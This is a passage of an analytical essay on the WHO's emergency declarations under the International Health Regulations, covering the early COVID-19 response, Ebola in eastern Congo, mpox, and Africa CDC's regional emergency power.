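COVID-19 is caused by SARS-CoV-2, a coronavirus that was unknown before doctors in the Chinese city of Wuhan began seeing patients with it in December 2019. The WHO later estimated that the pandemic led to about 14.9 million more deaths than normal in 2020 and 2021. Tedros Adhanom Ghebreyesus, who succeeded Margaret Chan as Director-General in 2017, declared an international emergency on 30 January 2020, 30 days after the WHO learned of the outbreak.

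Some critics, including the United States government, blame the WHO for moving slowly and deferring to China. Others think governments had a clear warning and waited. The fullest official account is the Independent Panel for Pandemic Preparedness and Response's *COVID-19* (2021), which the World Health Assembly requested in May 2020. Tedros chose the panel's two chairs, Ellen Johnson Sirleaf and Helen Clark. Its members included Joanne Liu, who had urged Chan to declare an emergency over Ebola in 2014, and Zhong Nanshan, a Chinese physician who had advised his own government on the outbreak. The panel saw internal WHO documents and interviewed officials in China, but it aimed to understand events rather than assign blame, so its report is more useful for learning what happened than for judging who broke the rules.

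### How the WHO found out

On 24 December 2019, doctors in Wuhan sent a sample from a pneumonia patient to a private laboratory because the usual treatments were not working. Many of the early patients had visited the Huanan Seafood Market, but some had not. One woman had been to the market, and her husband and son, who had not, had chest scans similar to hers. The Independent Panel concluded that by the end of the month there were signs that the virus was probably passing between people, though no proof.

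Wuhan's health commission sent hospitals two urgent notices about the cluster on 30 December. A Chinese business news outlet, Finance Sina, reported one of them the next morning, and the WHO learned of the outbreak that day by three routes:

- its software for scanning public sources picked up a machine translation of the article on ProMED, a website that circulates reports of outbreaks;
- Taiwan's Centers for Disease Control, which had also seen the news, emailed the WHO to ask for more information;
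- WHO staff in China noticed a public bulletin in which Wuhan's health commission described 27 cases.

None of these was a notification from China under Article 6. The cluster probably required one, because unexplained pneumonia cases were serious and unusual. But outsiders do not know when China completed the assessment that starts the 24-hour limit. China maintains that it reported promptly and kept the WHO informed from 3 January.

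Taiwanese officials later said that the reference to patients in isolation in Taiwan's email was a warning of spread between people. The WHO replied that Taiwan had asked a question and had not mentioned such spread. Both descriptions fit the text, in which Taiwan reported at least seven cases of atypical pneumonia and asked what the WHO knew.

The WHO asked China for information on 1 January and made a formal request for verification under Article 10 on 3 January. Chinese officials briefed the WHO's Beijing office that day on the first 44 cases. China therefore met the 24-hour limit only if it ran from the formal request rather than the first inquiry. The WHO published what it knew on Twitter on 4 January. The next day it alerted all governments through its confidential site and issued a public notice.

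This was much faster than in 2003, when the WHO received its first official report of SARS 87 days after the first known case. The improvement owed much to the automatic searching that the 2005 Regulations had made legitimate, but it also depended on a Chinese news outlet publishing an internal notice.

### The genome and the question of contagion

The Wuhan Institute of Virology had sequenced almost the entire genome of the virus by 2 January. A Shanghai laboratory submitted a complete sequence to an open database on 5 January, but the sequence was not public until 11 January. Other countries needed it to develop tests and begin work on vaccines.

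The Associated Press (2020), in *China delayed releasing coronavirus info, frustrating WHO*, attributed the delay to strict controls on information and to competition within China's health system. It reported that on 3 January the National Health Commission forbade laboratories to publish on the virus without permission. The Shanghai team published anyway, and the authorities closed its laboratory the next day for "rectification". The AP also obtained recordings of internal WHO meetings in which officials complained that China was not giving them the patient data they needed to judge how the virus was spreading, while the WHO publicly praised China's openness.

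Article 6 requires states to keep the WHO informed, including about laboratory results, but the 2005 text does not mention genetic sequences, so a lawyer could argue that China had no duty to release the genome by a particular day. The argument is much weaker for the patient data, because Article 6 expressly covers case numbers and the conditions affecting the spread of the disease.

Without much of this data, the WHO had to advise other governments on how contagious the disease was. On 14 January it tweeted that Chinese investigators had found "no clear evidence" of transmission between people. The same day, one of its senior scientists told journalists that limited transmission was possible. Thailand had confirmed the first case outside China on 13 January, in a traveller from Wuhan.

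WHO staff visited Wuhan on 20 and 21 January, five days after China agreed to the trip. On 20 January Chinese experts, most prominently Zhong, announced on national television that the virus was spreading between people and had infected health workers. The WHO's regional office confirmed on 21 January that there was "at least some human-to-human transmission", according to Medical Xpress (2021).

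The Independent Panel thought the WHO had passed on the alert promptly but described the risk too cautiously. The WHO had told health workers how to protect themselves and had said that transmission between people was possible. The panel thought it could also have advised governments to assume that the virus was spreading between people until evidence showed otherwise. SARS, a related virus, had spread that way 17 years earlier. Under such a policy, the WHO would sometimes raise the alarm over a cluster that turned out to be harmless, as many clusters of pneumonia do.

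### The committee divides

Tedros convened the Emergency Committee on 22 January. The members split almost evenly, met again the next day and advised against declaring an emergency. According to their published statement, several of them thought it was too early, given the restrictive, all-or-nothing nature of the declaration. Tedros accepted the advice, though it did not bind him. He said the outbreak was an emergency in China but not yet a global one.

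China closed off Wuhan, a city of about 11 million people, on 23 January. It had by then reported 830 cases and 25 deaths.

Tedros travelled to Beijing and met China's president, Xi Jinping, before reconvening the committee on 30 January. By then there were 98 cases in 18 countries outside China, and the virus had spread locally in four of them. The committee recommended a declaration, and Tedros made it the same day.

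The Independent Panel judged that the outbreak had probably met the criteria by 22 January. That judgement is sound, because the virus was new, it had already reached other countries, and containing it would need their cooperation. The panel had already questioned the timing in its *Second report on progress* (2021), saying it was "not clear" why the committee did not meet before 22 January (quoted in MEAWW's *How did China and WHO fail to control Covid-19?*).

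Patel and George go further in *Updating the International Health Regulations* (2021), saying it is widely accepted that the declaration was late and wasted valuable time. They cite economic studies, which show how much the pandemic cost. Whether an earlier declaration would have reduced that cost depends on how governments would have responded.

### February and the word "pandemic"

On 30 January the committee said it was "still possible to interrupt virus spread" if countries detected cases early, isolated and treated patients, traced their contacts and promoted social distancing. On 4 February Tedros told governments that there were 176 cases in 24 countries outside China. Only a minority of governments began a coordinated response in February, which the Independent Panel called "a lost month".

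Italy responded formally to the threat but still missed the virus spreading within its borders. It declared a national state of emergency on 31 January, the day after the WHO's declaration, and Lundgren and colleagues found that it was the first of the 180 countries they studied to do so. It also suspended flights from China. Three weeks later, doctors in Lombardy found that the virus was already spreading there. Like many countries, Italy had at first tested mainly people with symptoms who had recently been to China, so it was unlikely to find anyone infected within Italy.

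Governments were also slow to buy equipment. In early February, Tedros warned that supplies of masks and protective suits faced delays of four to six months. By March, manufacturers could not meet an estimated 40% of the need. By April, 75 countries had restricted exports of medical supplies and medicines.

Many officials and commentators began to press the WHO to call the outbreak a pandemic. Tedros did so on 11 March, citing alarm at both the spread of the virus and the lack of action. The WHO had by then counted 118,000 cases in 114 countries. The word "pandemic" had no legal force then, but most governments nonetheless took concerted action later that month, when hospitals in Italy were already full and the word had made headlines worldwide.

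The table sets the main steps against the duties in the Regulations.

| Date | Event | Duty | Was it met? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30–31 December 2019 | Wuhan alerts its hospitals, then the public | China: notify within 24 hours of assessment (Article 6) | Contested, since the WHO learned from public sources |
| 1–3 January 2020 | The WHO asks about the cluster and China replies | China: answer a verification request within 24 hours (Article 10) | Yes from the formal request, no from the first inquiry |
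| 5 January | The WHO alerts all governments | WHO: pass on what states need to respond (Article 11) | Yes |
| 2–20 January | China holds back the genome and patient data | China: keep sending timely and detailed information (Article 6) | Contested on the genome, probably not on patient data |
| 22–23 January | The committee splits and Tedros waits | WHO: decide on the criteria, after taking advice (Article 12) | Procedure followed, judgement disputed |
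| 30 January | Tedros declares an emergency | WHO: issue temporary recommendations (Article 15) | Yes |
| From late January | Governments restrict travel | States: report and justify the measures within 48 hours (Article 43) | Mostly not, in the first weeks |
| 11 March | Tedros calls the outbreak a pandemic | None | Does not apply |

Governments broke no rule by waiting in February, because the Regulations do not oblige them to act on a declaration.

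### Two reviews, two diagnoses

A second inquiry, by a Review Committee on the Regulations under Lothar Wieler, the head of Germany's public health institute, ran at the same time as the Independent Panel's. In WHO's *Report of the Review Committee* (2021), the committee said it thought most of the Regulations were well designed. It put more of the blame on governments, which had applied them only in part, had not known them well enough or had deliberately ignored them.

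The Independent Panel also blamed the rules, calling them "a conservative instrument" that slowed action. Software now detects a possible outbreak within hours, but officials must then verify it, keep the state's information confidential and wait until the evidence meets a threshold. The panel saw a bias towards inaction, and argued that everyone from local doctors upwards sees only disadvantages in drawing attention to an outbreak. Health Policy Watch's *Sweeping Report on COVID Pandemic* quotes the panel calling the alert system "too slow—and too meek".

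Patel and George also blame the rules, citing unclear criteria for notification and an emergency declaration with no intermediate level. But they begin with countries' weak core capacities, citing a survey in which two-thirds of states had not met their obligations and a study of 182 countries in which only half had adequate operational readiness. They attribute these shortfalls mainly to poverty rather than indifference.

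Differences in capacity do not explain the pandemic's early results well. The Independent Panel found that countries' preparedness scores did not predict their performance, whether the scores came from outside evaluations or from the countries themselves, whose self-assessments averaged 64 out of 100. The United States ranked first on one independent index of preparedness and did badly. The panel compared deaths reported in the first 50 days after each country's first death. Countries with few tests would have missed many deaths, so some poor countries may look more successful than they were. Under-reporting cannot explain the poor results of rich countries with high scores, which the panel attributed to differences in political leadership, public trust and the ability to adapt quickly.

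The evidence against the WHO is strongest for January. It relied on China for data and access, as it had relied on Guinea in 2014, and it praised China publicly while its own staff had a less favorable picture. The recordings suggest that officials were trying to coax more information out of China, not helping to hide it. Praise was a reasonable tactic for a body that cannot demand entry, but it misled governments that took it at face value. China's authorities had more information than the WHO and more power to act on it. The Week's *Independent panel slams China and WHO over Covid-19 response* quotes the panel's finding that Chinese authorities could have applied public health measures "more forcefully" in January.

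The evidence against governments is strongest for February. The Independent Panel estimated that Tedros declared the emergency about eight days late, but most governments then took nearly six weeks to act on it. They had the same public warnings as the governments that moved quickly. Taiwan began checking passengers from Wuhan on 31 December, although it is not a member of the WHO. Several countries in east and south-east Asia adapted systems they had built after SARS. The panel attributed the general inaction to a failure to appreciate the threat and a belief that waiting would cost less.

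The panel supported this with a review of 28 countries. Those that tried to stop the virus altogether, such as New Zealand, South Korea, Singapore, Thailand and Vietnam, did far better than those that denied the danger or delayed. The panel chose the countries partly for having the best, worst and median death rates, which tends to make the difference between policies look larger. Some of the successful countries are also islands or have few land crossings. Even so, the variety of responses shows that the WHO's warning was good enough for a government that was ready to act.

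The two failures were connected because the WHO's advice in January left governments uncertain about transmission, and its declaration gave them little guidance on which measures to take first. The panel therefore recommended that, on the day of any declaration, the WHO issue clear guidance on who should do what.

### What earlier action might have changed

*Effect of non-pharmaceutical interventions to contain COVID-19 in China* (Lai, Ruktanonchai and colleagues, 2020) used anonymised movement data to simulate how the virus spread between Chinese cities. It estimated that mainland China would have had 66% fewer cases by the end of February if control measures had begun one week earlier, 86% fewer if two weeks earlier, and 95% fewer if three weeks earlier.

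Exponential growth explains most of this result. If cases double every *d* days, acting *t* days earlier reduces them by a fraction of about 1 − 2^(−*t*/*d*). With a doubling time of 4.8 days, the formula gives reductions of 64%, 87% and 95% for one, two and three weeks, close to the full simulation. The result is therefore sensitive to how quickly cases were doubling in January, which is hard to measure when many patients go untested.

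The larger assumption is that the same measures would have been possible earlier and equally effective. On 2 January, three weeks before the closure of Wuhan, officials knew of about 44 cases and no deaths. Few governments would have confined millions of people on that evidence, and the public might not have complied. Acting one week earlier is more plausible, since China would have needed only to admit by 16 January what its experts announced on 20 January.

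Pei, Kandula and Shaman (2020) made a similar estimate in *Differential Effects of Intervention Timing on COVID-19 Spread in the United States*. They fitted a model to county case and death counts and estimated that the same restrictions one week earlier in March would have prevented roughly half of the deaths reported by 3 May. This estimate has the same weakness. Americans stayed at home in mid-March partly because they had seen what was happening in Italy and New York, and an earlier order would have come before much of that news. Neither study shows that the deaths would have been prevented rather than delayed, because a country that relaxed its measures would still have had a large epidemic later.

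Neither study tested an earlier declaration by the WHO. A declaration on 22 January would have saved eight days only if governments had also acted eight days sooner. Most governments took little notice of the actual declaration, so the gain would probably have been smaller, and the countries most likely to benefit were those that responded quickly anyway.

### Were the travel restrictions wrong?

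On 30 January the Emergency Committee did not recommend any restrictions on travel or trade. The next day the United States announced that it would bar most foreigners who had recently been in China. A WHO situation report of 7 February listed 72 States Parties with travel restrictions, but only 23 of those states had reported them to the WHO. Compliance with Article 43 was therefore poor, although better than in 2009, when no state reported its measures unprompted. By late April the United Nations' tourism agency found that every destination in the world had travel restrictions.

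The WHO had several reasons for advising against travel restrictions. Studies of influenza had suggested that closing borders delays an epidemic by only days or weeks. Restrictions can hold up health workers and supplies, and did so in 2020. They also discourage governments from reporting outbreaks. China had closed off Wuhan itself, so the WHO could argue that the main source of infected travellers was already under control.

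In *The effect of travel restrictions on the spread of the 2019 novel coronavirus (COVID-19) outbreak*, Chinazzi, Davis and colleagues (2020) used a model to estimate that the closure of Wuhan delayed the epidemic in the rest of mainland China by only three to five days, because infected people had already left. But it reduced the number of cases reaching other countries by nearly 80% until mid-February. In the model, even a lasting 90% cut in travel to and from mainland China had only a modest effect on the epidemic unless countries also reduced transmission at home by half or more.

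These findings support part of each side's case. Restrictions gave governments time to prepare, but this helped little if they did not use it. The United States restricted travel from China early but went through February without a working national test. It allowed travel from most of Europe until mid-March, and genetic studies later traced much of New York's first wave to Europe. Countries that combined strict borders with testing, contact tracing and quarantine did much better. They usually introduced these measures at about the same time, so it is difficult to say how much the border restrictions contributed.

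Burns, Movsisyan and colleagues reviewed 62 studies, most of them modelling studies, in *International travel-related control measures to contain the COVID-19 pandemic* (2021). They concluded that travel restrictions may limit the spread of disease across borders, but rated the certainty of most of the evidence as very low. This evidence is too weak to show whether the advice of 30 January was right or a serious error.

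The WHO moved some way towards its critics within a month. On 29 February it still advised against travel restrictions in general, but accepted that they could be justified at the start of an outbreak, when even a few days might help a country prepare. The revised advice is better suited to a new virus that spreads through the air. But a restriction can be sensible for the country that imposes it and still discourage other countries from reporting outbreaks, and better science cannot remove that conflict.

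### The search for the origin

The Assembly also asked the Director-General in May 2020 to help find out where the virus came from. Chinese officials had closed and cleaned the Huanan market between 31 December and 1 January, before any foreign investigator could sample the live animals sold there. The Independent Panel noted that later studies linked only 55–66% of the early confirmed cases to the market, so it may have been a place where the virus spread quickly rather than where it first infected people.

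The WHO had no right of inspection, so it had to negotiate the terms of its study of the virus's origins with China. A joint team, half Chinese and half international, worked in Wuhan from mid-January to early February 2021. In March it reported that the virus had probably reached people from bats through another animal, and called an escape from a laboratory "extremely unlikely". Some international members said that China had given them summaries of the early cases but withheld the raw records.

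Tedros did not accept the conclusion about a laboratory. On the day the team published, he said that all hypotheses remained open and that its members had struggled to get data. Fourteen governments, including the United States, Britain and Japan, complained of the delay and the lack of access. In July 2021 Tedros proposed a second phase that would include audits of laboratories in Wuhan. China rejected the plan within a week and said that further searches should be in other countries.

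Later that year the WHO set up a standing group of outside experts, the Scientific Advisory Group for the Origins of Novel Pathogens. The group still depended on what governments chose to share. Early in 2023 Chinese researchers uploaded genetic data from swabs taken in the market three years earlier. Foreign scientists downloaded the data and found DNA from raccoon dogs, which can catch the virus, in some of the samples that had tested positive. The Chinese researchers then withdrew the data. The data confirmed that susceptible animals had been at the market but did not prove that they had been infected. The WHO said that China should have shared the data at the start.

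The advisory group published its assessment in June 2025. The members judged that the available evidence pointed towards infection from an animal, either directly from bats or through another species. They could neither investigate nor exclude a laboratory accident, because China had not supplied what they had asked for:

- genetic sequences from hundreds of early patients;
- details of the animals sold in Wuhan's markets;
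- information on the research and safety conditions at the city's laboratories.

One member had resigned, and three others asked the group to remove their names from the report. The group had also asked other governments for the intelligence behind their claims about a laboratory but had not received it. Several intelligence agencies lean towards a laboratory accident as the origin, mostly with low confidence, and have published little of their evidence.

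The inquiry helped in one respect, because it let the WHO state publicly which records were missing and which government held them. This damaged China's reputation, but China has not handed over the records, and the Regulations provide no further step. An inspector with a right of entry might still have found nothing in 2021, since the animals were gone and a laboratory would have had a year to clean up its records. A right of entry would have been most useful in the first days of January 2020, for finding the source and learning how the virus was spreading.

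The Independent Panel asked governments to give the WHO this power, with access to sites at short notice and standing visas for its experts. It also wanted the WHO to be free to publish information about a possible pandemic without a government's approval. The panel proposed a single seven-year term for the Director-General, who now depends for re-election on governments he may need to criticise. Tedros won a second five-year term in 2022. The 2024 amendments created a new category of alert, the pandemic emergency, but did not give the WHO short-notice access or the right to publish without approval.

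Governments were more willing to spend money, but on a smaller scale than the $5–10 billion a year the panel had called for to fund preparedness. In February 2026, six years after the declaration, WHO reported that the Pandemic Fund, which it had founded with the World Bank, had granted just over $1.2 billion in its first three rounds. WHO called the progress since 2020 "fragile and uneven" and warned that governments were moving money from health to defence.

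## Ebola in eastern Congo and mpox: disputes over when to declare

Six months before the COVID-19 committee split, a different Emergency Committee had already advised Tedros three times against declaring an emergency over Ebola in the east of the Democratic Republic of the Congo, and he had accepted its advice each time. In 2022 he declared an emergency over mpox although most committee members opposed it. When mpox surged in Africa in 2024, a regional body declared its own emergency a day before he did. The definition of an international emergency stayed the same, so the differences come from how people applied it.

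### Eastern Congo: three meetings without a declaration

Congo's health ministry notified the WHO of Ebola in North Kivu province on 1 August 2018, and the virus later appeared in neighbouring Ituri. Armed groups were active in the area, and many residents distrusted the health workers. Responders gave an experimental vaccine to patients' contacts and to the contacts of those contacts.

The committee first met on 17 October 2018, after 216 cases and 139 deaths. WHO's *Statement on the October 2018 meeting of the IHR Emergency Committee* (2018) rated the risk of spread as low for the world but "very high" for Congo and the region. WHO had already warned nine neighbouring countries. Members expected the situation to deteriorate significantly without a stronger response, but they advised against a declaration. The statement did not explain which condition the outbreak failed to meet. *No emergency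 declaration for Ebola, WHO says* (Ravelo, 2018) gives one reason the experts cited, that "not a single case has been exported".

The committee met again on 12 April 2019. Transmission had recently increased in some places, and the regional risk was still very high. Members advised that there was "no added benefit" to a declaration at that stage, according to WHO's *Statement on the meeting of the International Health Regulations (2005) Emergency Committee* (2019).

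By the third meeting, on 14 June, there had been 2,108 cases and 1,411 deaths, and an infected family had carried the virus into Uganda. The committee now accepted that the outbreak was extraordinary and had spread internationally, but still advised that it did not meet all three conditions because, in its view, formal temporary recommendations would not improve the response.

Preben Aavitsland, the committee's acting chair, told journalists that a declaration would only allow the WHO to share information against an affected country's wishes and to issue temporary recommendations (WHO, *Emergency Committee press conference*, transcript, 2019). Congo and Uganda were already open about their cases, and governments were already following the WHO's advice, so he saw "nothing to be gained" from declaring. He also said a declaration might lead people to mistake the outbreak for a global emergency.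 Airlines might then stop flying to the area and governments might close their borders, which would severely harm Congo's economy.

The committee was also "deeply disappointed" by the lack of money. The WHO had received $43.6 million of the $98 million it needed for February to July, and had cut back its preparations in neighbouring countries. But Aavitsland said that declaring an emergency to raise funds would be "a misuse of the instrument".

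### Testing the reasons

PBS's *Ebola outbreak in Congo is not yet a global emergency, UN says* (2019) reported that some experts thought the outbreak had met the criteria long before June. Their case is strong, because the committee's reasons for not declaring an emergency do not match the three conditions in Article 1.

The lack of exported cases in October did not rule out a declaration, because the definition requires only a risk of spread to other states, and the WHO had rated the regional risk as very high. A risk to Uganda and Rwanda meets this condition even if Europe is safe. The reason given in April, "no added benefit", is not one of the definition's conditions.

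The June reason seems to address Article 1's criterion of a need for a coordinated international response, but the committee instead considered whether formal recommendations would add anything to the response already under way. United Nations agencies, peacekeepers and foreign donors were working with Congo's government to contain the outbreak, and the committee itself had just called for more international help. If a good international response removes the need for a declaration, an outbreak could fail the Article 1 test because it was already receiving the international response it required.

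Aavitsland also misstated the law when he told reporters that states "have to follow" temporary recommendations, which are only advice. He counted the attention a declaration attracts as a drawback, because it might lead to closed borders, but not as a benefit, although the WHO had less than half the money it needed.

The committee's fear that governments would close borders was still reasonable. About 15,000 people crossed from the Congolese city of Goma to Rwanda every day, and closing official crossings pushes travellers onto paths where nobody checks them for symptoms. But this argument against declaring applies at every stage of an outbreak. Governments are likely to react more strongly to a large epidemic than a small one, so a committee that waits for the danger of overreaction to pass may wait until the outbreak is much worse.

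### Goma and the declaration

In July a man with Ebola travelled by bus and then motorbike from Beni, the centre of the outbreak, to a clinic in Goma, a city of about two million people with an international airport. He was diagnosed within an hour of arriving and later died. Responders vaccinated 75 of his contacts. Nobody else in Goma was known to have Ebola when the committee met for the fourth time, on 17 July.

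By then there had been 2,512 cases and, according to The Conversation's *Ebola epidemic officially declared a global health emergency*, about 1,700 deaths. Attackers had killed two community health workers the week before. The committee advised that the outbreak now required a coordinated international response and so met the conditions for an emergency. Tedros declared one the same day, 350 days after Congo notified WHO of the outbreak.

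It is hard to see what had changed in law between June and July. The patient in Goma had not crossed a border, as the family in June had. WHO's *Statement on the meeting of the International Health Regulations (2005) Emergency Committee* (2019), issued after the July meeting, lists possible spread from Goma, renewed transmission in Beni, the danger to health workers and the failure of other countries to provide enough money and staff. Apart from the Goma case and the latest killings, these conditions were much the same in June. The committee advised countries not to close their borders and asked governments to work with airlines to keep them from going beyond WHO's advice.

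Tedros continued to separate the declaration from money, writing in a message quoted by UN News (2019) that an emergency "is not for fundraising" and that the WHO knew of no donor that had withheld funds for lack of a declaration. He was right that a small budget does not make an outbreak an emergency, but a persistent shortage of money and staff is evidence that an outbreak needs more international coordination than it is getting, which is relevant under Article 1.

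UN News' *UN Committee says Ebola in DR Congo still an international public health* reported 3,114 cases and 2,123 deaths as of October 2019. New cases since the declaration averaged fewer than 50 a week, compared with about 80 a week in July. The declaration may have helped, but vaccination and local work were also reducing transmission, and the figures cannot separate these effects. The outbreak ended in June 2020 after about 3,470 cases and nearly 2,300 deaths, and Tedros ended the emergency the next day.

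### How committees have applied the conditions

Other emergency committees have also departed from the definition, as the eastern Congo committee did. *An analysis of International Health Regulations Emergency Committees* (Mullen, Potter and colleagues, 2020) examined the official statements from all 66 meetings since the Regulations took effect. The meetings covered nine events: H1N1, MERS, polio, Ebola in West Africa, two Ebola outbreaks in Congo, Zika, yellow fever and COVID-19.

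For each statement, the researchers recorded which of the three conditions the committee cited and the words it used. They also recorded other factors, such as sustained community transmission, gaps in knowledge, upcoming mass gatherings, a threat to eradication and difficult settings such as war zones. They found that committees often did not specify which conditions an event had met, and interpreted the same condition differently across events.

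| Condition | When it counted towards an emergency | When committees treated similar facts differently |
|---|---|---|
| Extraordinary event | H1N1 and Zika, partly because experts knew too little about them | MERS and COVID-19, although both viruses were new |
| Risk of international spread | Polio, partly because of the pilgrimage to Mecca | MERS, where the committee did not cite the pilgrimage as a factor |
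| Need for a coordinated international response | H1N1, polio and Ebola in West Africa, where the need for coordination was enough | The two Congo outbreaks, where committees called for international support but did not treat the condition as met |

The sharpest contrast came in 2016, when the Zika committee recommended a declaration and the yellow fever committee advised against one. The Zika committee cited a suspected link between the mosquito-borne virus and neurological disorders. The statement from its first meeting did not mention a risk of international spread or a need for a coordinated response, while the yellow fever committee mentioned both.

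Mullen and colleagues left out press conferences, so they missed explanations like Aavitsland's. A committee may also have discussed a condition without mentioning it in its statement. The researchers accept this, but argue that the official statement should contain the reasons because what comes out at a press conference depends on journalists' questions. The sample is also smaller than it looks, since polio accounts for 22 of the 66 meetings and there are only nine events to compare. Some differences between events may have good medical explanations, but the difference over the pilgrimage is hard to justify, since the pilgrimage takes place in Saudi Arabia, the country with the most MERS cases.

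The researchers recommended that every committee give its evidence for each of the three conditions. They also recommended training members and including legal experts, since no specialist in global health law had sat on a committee. Lawrence Gostin, one of the researchers, made a similar criticism in a *Lancet* article with David Durrheim and Keymanthri Moodley. They wrote that the process often appears "more political than technical", according to Medical Brief.

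Better explanations would make declarations easier to check, but would not make the conditions for declaring an emergency precise. Craig, Sheel and colleagues (2026), in *What leads to a Public Health Emergency of International Concern?*, compare the Ebola and hantavirus outbreaks of May 2026 and attribute the different decisions to how each virus spread, its epidemic potential, its effect on travel and trade, and geopolitics, which is not among the conditions in Article 1.

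### Mpox in 2022: a declaration without a majority

Mpox is a viral disease related to smallpox. People in West and Central Africa had caught it from animals for decades. In May 2022 doctors began finding mpox, which the WHO then called monkeypox, in many countries with no previous cases, mostly among men who have sex with men. When the committee met on 23 June, the WHO had received reports of 3,040 cases in 47 countries.

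The committee advised by consensus against a declaration, although DW's *WHO* (2022) reported that a few members disagreed. Tedros later disclosed that 11 members had been against and three in favour. He agreed with the advice, according to WHO's *Final report by the first IHR (2005) Emergency Committee* (2022). Health Policy Watch's *WHO will reconsider declaring monkeypox a health emergency in 21 days* (2022) reported that the committee also listed developments that might change its view, including significant spread to more countries, cases among sex workers, and more cases among pregnant women, children and people with poorly controlled HIV. Outsiders could check the next decision against this list, whereas the Ebola committee had not provided such criteria in 2018 or 2019.

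By the second meeting, on 21 July, the outbreak had grown to more than 14,000 cases in 72 countries. Fifteen of the committee's 16 members took part; nine opposed a declaration and six supported it. The report, WHO (2022), set out the reasons on each side.

Supporters of a declaration thought the outbreak met all three conditions. Cases were rising and probably undercounted, experts did not fully understand how the virus was spreading, and immunity had declined since the eradication of smallpox. Supporters also cited a moral duty to use every available tool, because the community most affected outside Africa was the one that HIV had struck first. They expected a declaration to bring money, political commitment and better coordination on vaccines.

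Opponents thought the disease was mostly mild and that health services could still stop it by concentrating on the group most affected. Some countries already showed early signs of stable or falling cases. Opponents also feared that a declaration would increase stigma, especially in countries where homosexuality is a crime, and lead the public to seek vaccines that should go to people at high risk. The report does not record any opponent explicitly arguing that the outbreak failed one of the three conditions. As with Ebola, much of the disagreement was about the effects of a declaration.

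Tedros declared an emergency on 23 July. At a press conference (WHO, 2022), he went through the five factors that Article 12 requires him to consider. He said that countries' reports showed rapid spread, the outbreak met the three conditions, the committee had not reached a consensus, and the scientific evidence left many unknowns. The WHO rated the risk as high in Europe and moderate elsewhere, and the risk of interference with international traffic as low for the moment.

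Tedros said he had to act as a "tie-breaker", although the committee had voted nine to six against a declaration. Michael Ryan, who led the WHO's emergency work, argued that Tedros was not going against the committee because it had reached no consensus, which understates the majority's opposition. Tedros did not need a tie to act, because the committee only advises. Presenting the committee as undecided let him overrule the majority without openly breaking with the custom of following the committee's advice. His declaration was the first under the Regulations that a committee had not recommended.

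In July 2022 Tedros gave the unknowns about mpox as one of his reasons to declare, whereas in January 2020 the COVID-19 committee had asked for more information before it would recommend a declaration. The regulations' definition of an emergency supports his approach better, because it is based on risk, which people usually have to judge before they have good data.

He ended this emergency on 11 May 2023, after countries had reported almost 90% fewer cases in the previous three months than in the three months before that. The fall does not prove that the declaration worked, because cases in some countries had begun to level off before it, and vaccination and changes in behaviour among the men most at risk also reduced transmission.

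### Two declarations in two days

In 2024 mpox surged in more than a dozen African countries, with the Democratic Republic of the Congo at the centre. On 13 August the Africa Centres for Disease Control and Prevention (Africa CDC), the African Union's health agency, declared a "public health emergency of continental security". Tedros declared an international emergency the next day, this time on his committee's advice.

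African governments had created the agency after the Ebola epidemic in West Africa, when many African health leaders felt that the rest of the world had been slow to help. In 2022, after African countries had struggled to obtain COVID-19 vaccines, the governments gave it more autonomy and the power to declare continental emergencies. The European Union gave itself a similar power the same year.

*Dealing with mpox in southeast Asia*, an editorial in *The Lancet Regional Health – Southeast Asia*, criticized the WHO for not acting in July 2024, when Uganda, Rwanda, Kenya and Burundi reported mpox for the first time. The criticism is fair, since spread to four more countries was clear evidence of international risk. The editorial also warned that ending the emergency when cases fell in rich countries would be an injustice.

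It is less clear that Africa CDC's declaration pushed the WHO into acting, because Tedros had already announced on 7 August that he would convene a committee. The prospect of a continental declaration may still have influenced him, but the one-day gap between the two declarations does not prove it.

### Habibi's argument and the case for a second alarm

Roojin Habibi, a global health lawyer, examined these events in an essay for *AJIL Unbound*, an online journal of international law. Global Strategy Lab's *Who Has the Power to Declare a Global Health Emergency?* (2026) describes the essay as a study of the promise and pitfalls of regional alerts. Habibi sees Africa CDC's power to declare a continental emergency as a legitimate response to a system that has long treated African outbreaks as less urgent. She cites the late declaration over Ebola in 2014, which came only once the virus had begun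 to threaten rich countries. A continental declaration lets African governments signal that an outbreak is urgent without waiting for WHO.

But she doubts that the power will achieve its purpose. Neither Africa CDC nor the WHO has the money or staff to deliver vaccines, tests and health workers quickly on its own, so both depend on the same donors. More declarations could confuse governments and strengthen a pattern of money arriving in a crisis and disappearing afterwards. Habibi had served on the expert committee that reviewed proposed amendments to the Regulations. Some governments wanted the WHO to be able to declare regional emergencies, but the committee warned against duplicating alerts, since the WHO had already used its existing power for outbreaks confined largely to one region. The 2024 amendments did not include a regional alert.

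Others are more enthusiastic. *From PHEIC to PHECs* (2026) presents the continental power to declare emergencies as pivotal, and cites criticism of the membership, deliberations and criteria of the WHO's committees. The strongest practical argument for the power is that one cautious official can no longer keep an outbreak from being formally declared an emergency. In June 2019 only the WHO's Director-General could have declared an international emergency over eastern Congo, whatever critics thought of the committee's reasons.

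A second body could catch emergencies that the first misses. If each misses one real emergency in four and they judge independently, both will miss only one in sixteen. But there would also be more false alarms. If each wrongly declares an emergency over one harmless event in ten, at least one of them will do so over 19% of such events. In practice, two health agencies are far from independent, since they rely on reports from the same governments and often consult the same scientists. A second body therefore helps most when the first has the facts but hesitates, as in 2014, and much less when a government is hiding an outbreak.

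Africa CDC also has weaknesses as an alternative. Its statute does not define a continental emergency, so the experts who advised it in 2024 had to write their own definition and criteria. The statute also requires "close consultation" with the affected member states. Governments that fear losing trade could press a regional agency as they pressed the WHO in 2014, perhaps more easily because the agency has fewer members. A continental declaration also has no legal effect under the Regulations. It does not let the WHO issue temporary recommendations or share a state's confidential reports, and states must still notify the WHO.

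In 2024 the two bodies coordinated better than critics of duplication might have expected. By September Africa CDC and the WHO's African office had agreed on a joint plan with a single budget and a common monitoring system. Coordination was easier, however, because Africa CDC and the WHO had declared mpox an emergency within a day of each other. A year later they disagreed. On 4 September 2025 Africa CDC decided that mpox was still a continental emergency. The next day Tedros ended the international emergency, citing sustained falls in cases and deaths in the worst-affected countries and a better understanding of how the virus spread. Both positions were defensible, since a disease can remain a serious threat to a continent after the danger to the rest of the world has declined. But African health ministries now had conflicting official answers on whether the emergency was over.

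## Ebola in Congo, 2026: a fast declaration and a large epidemic

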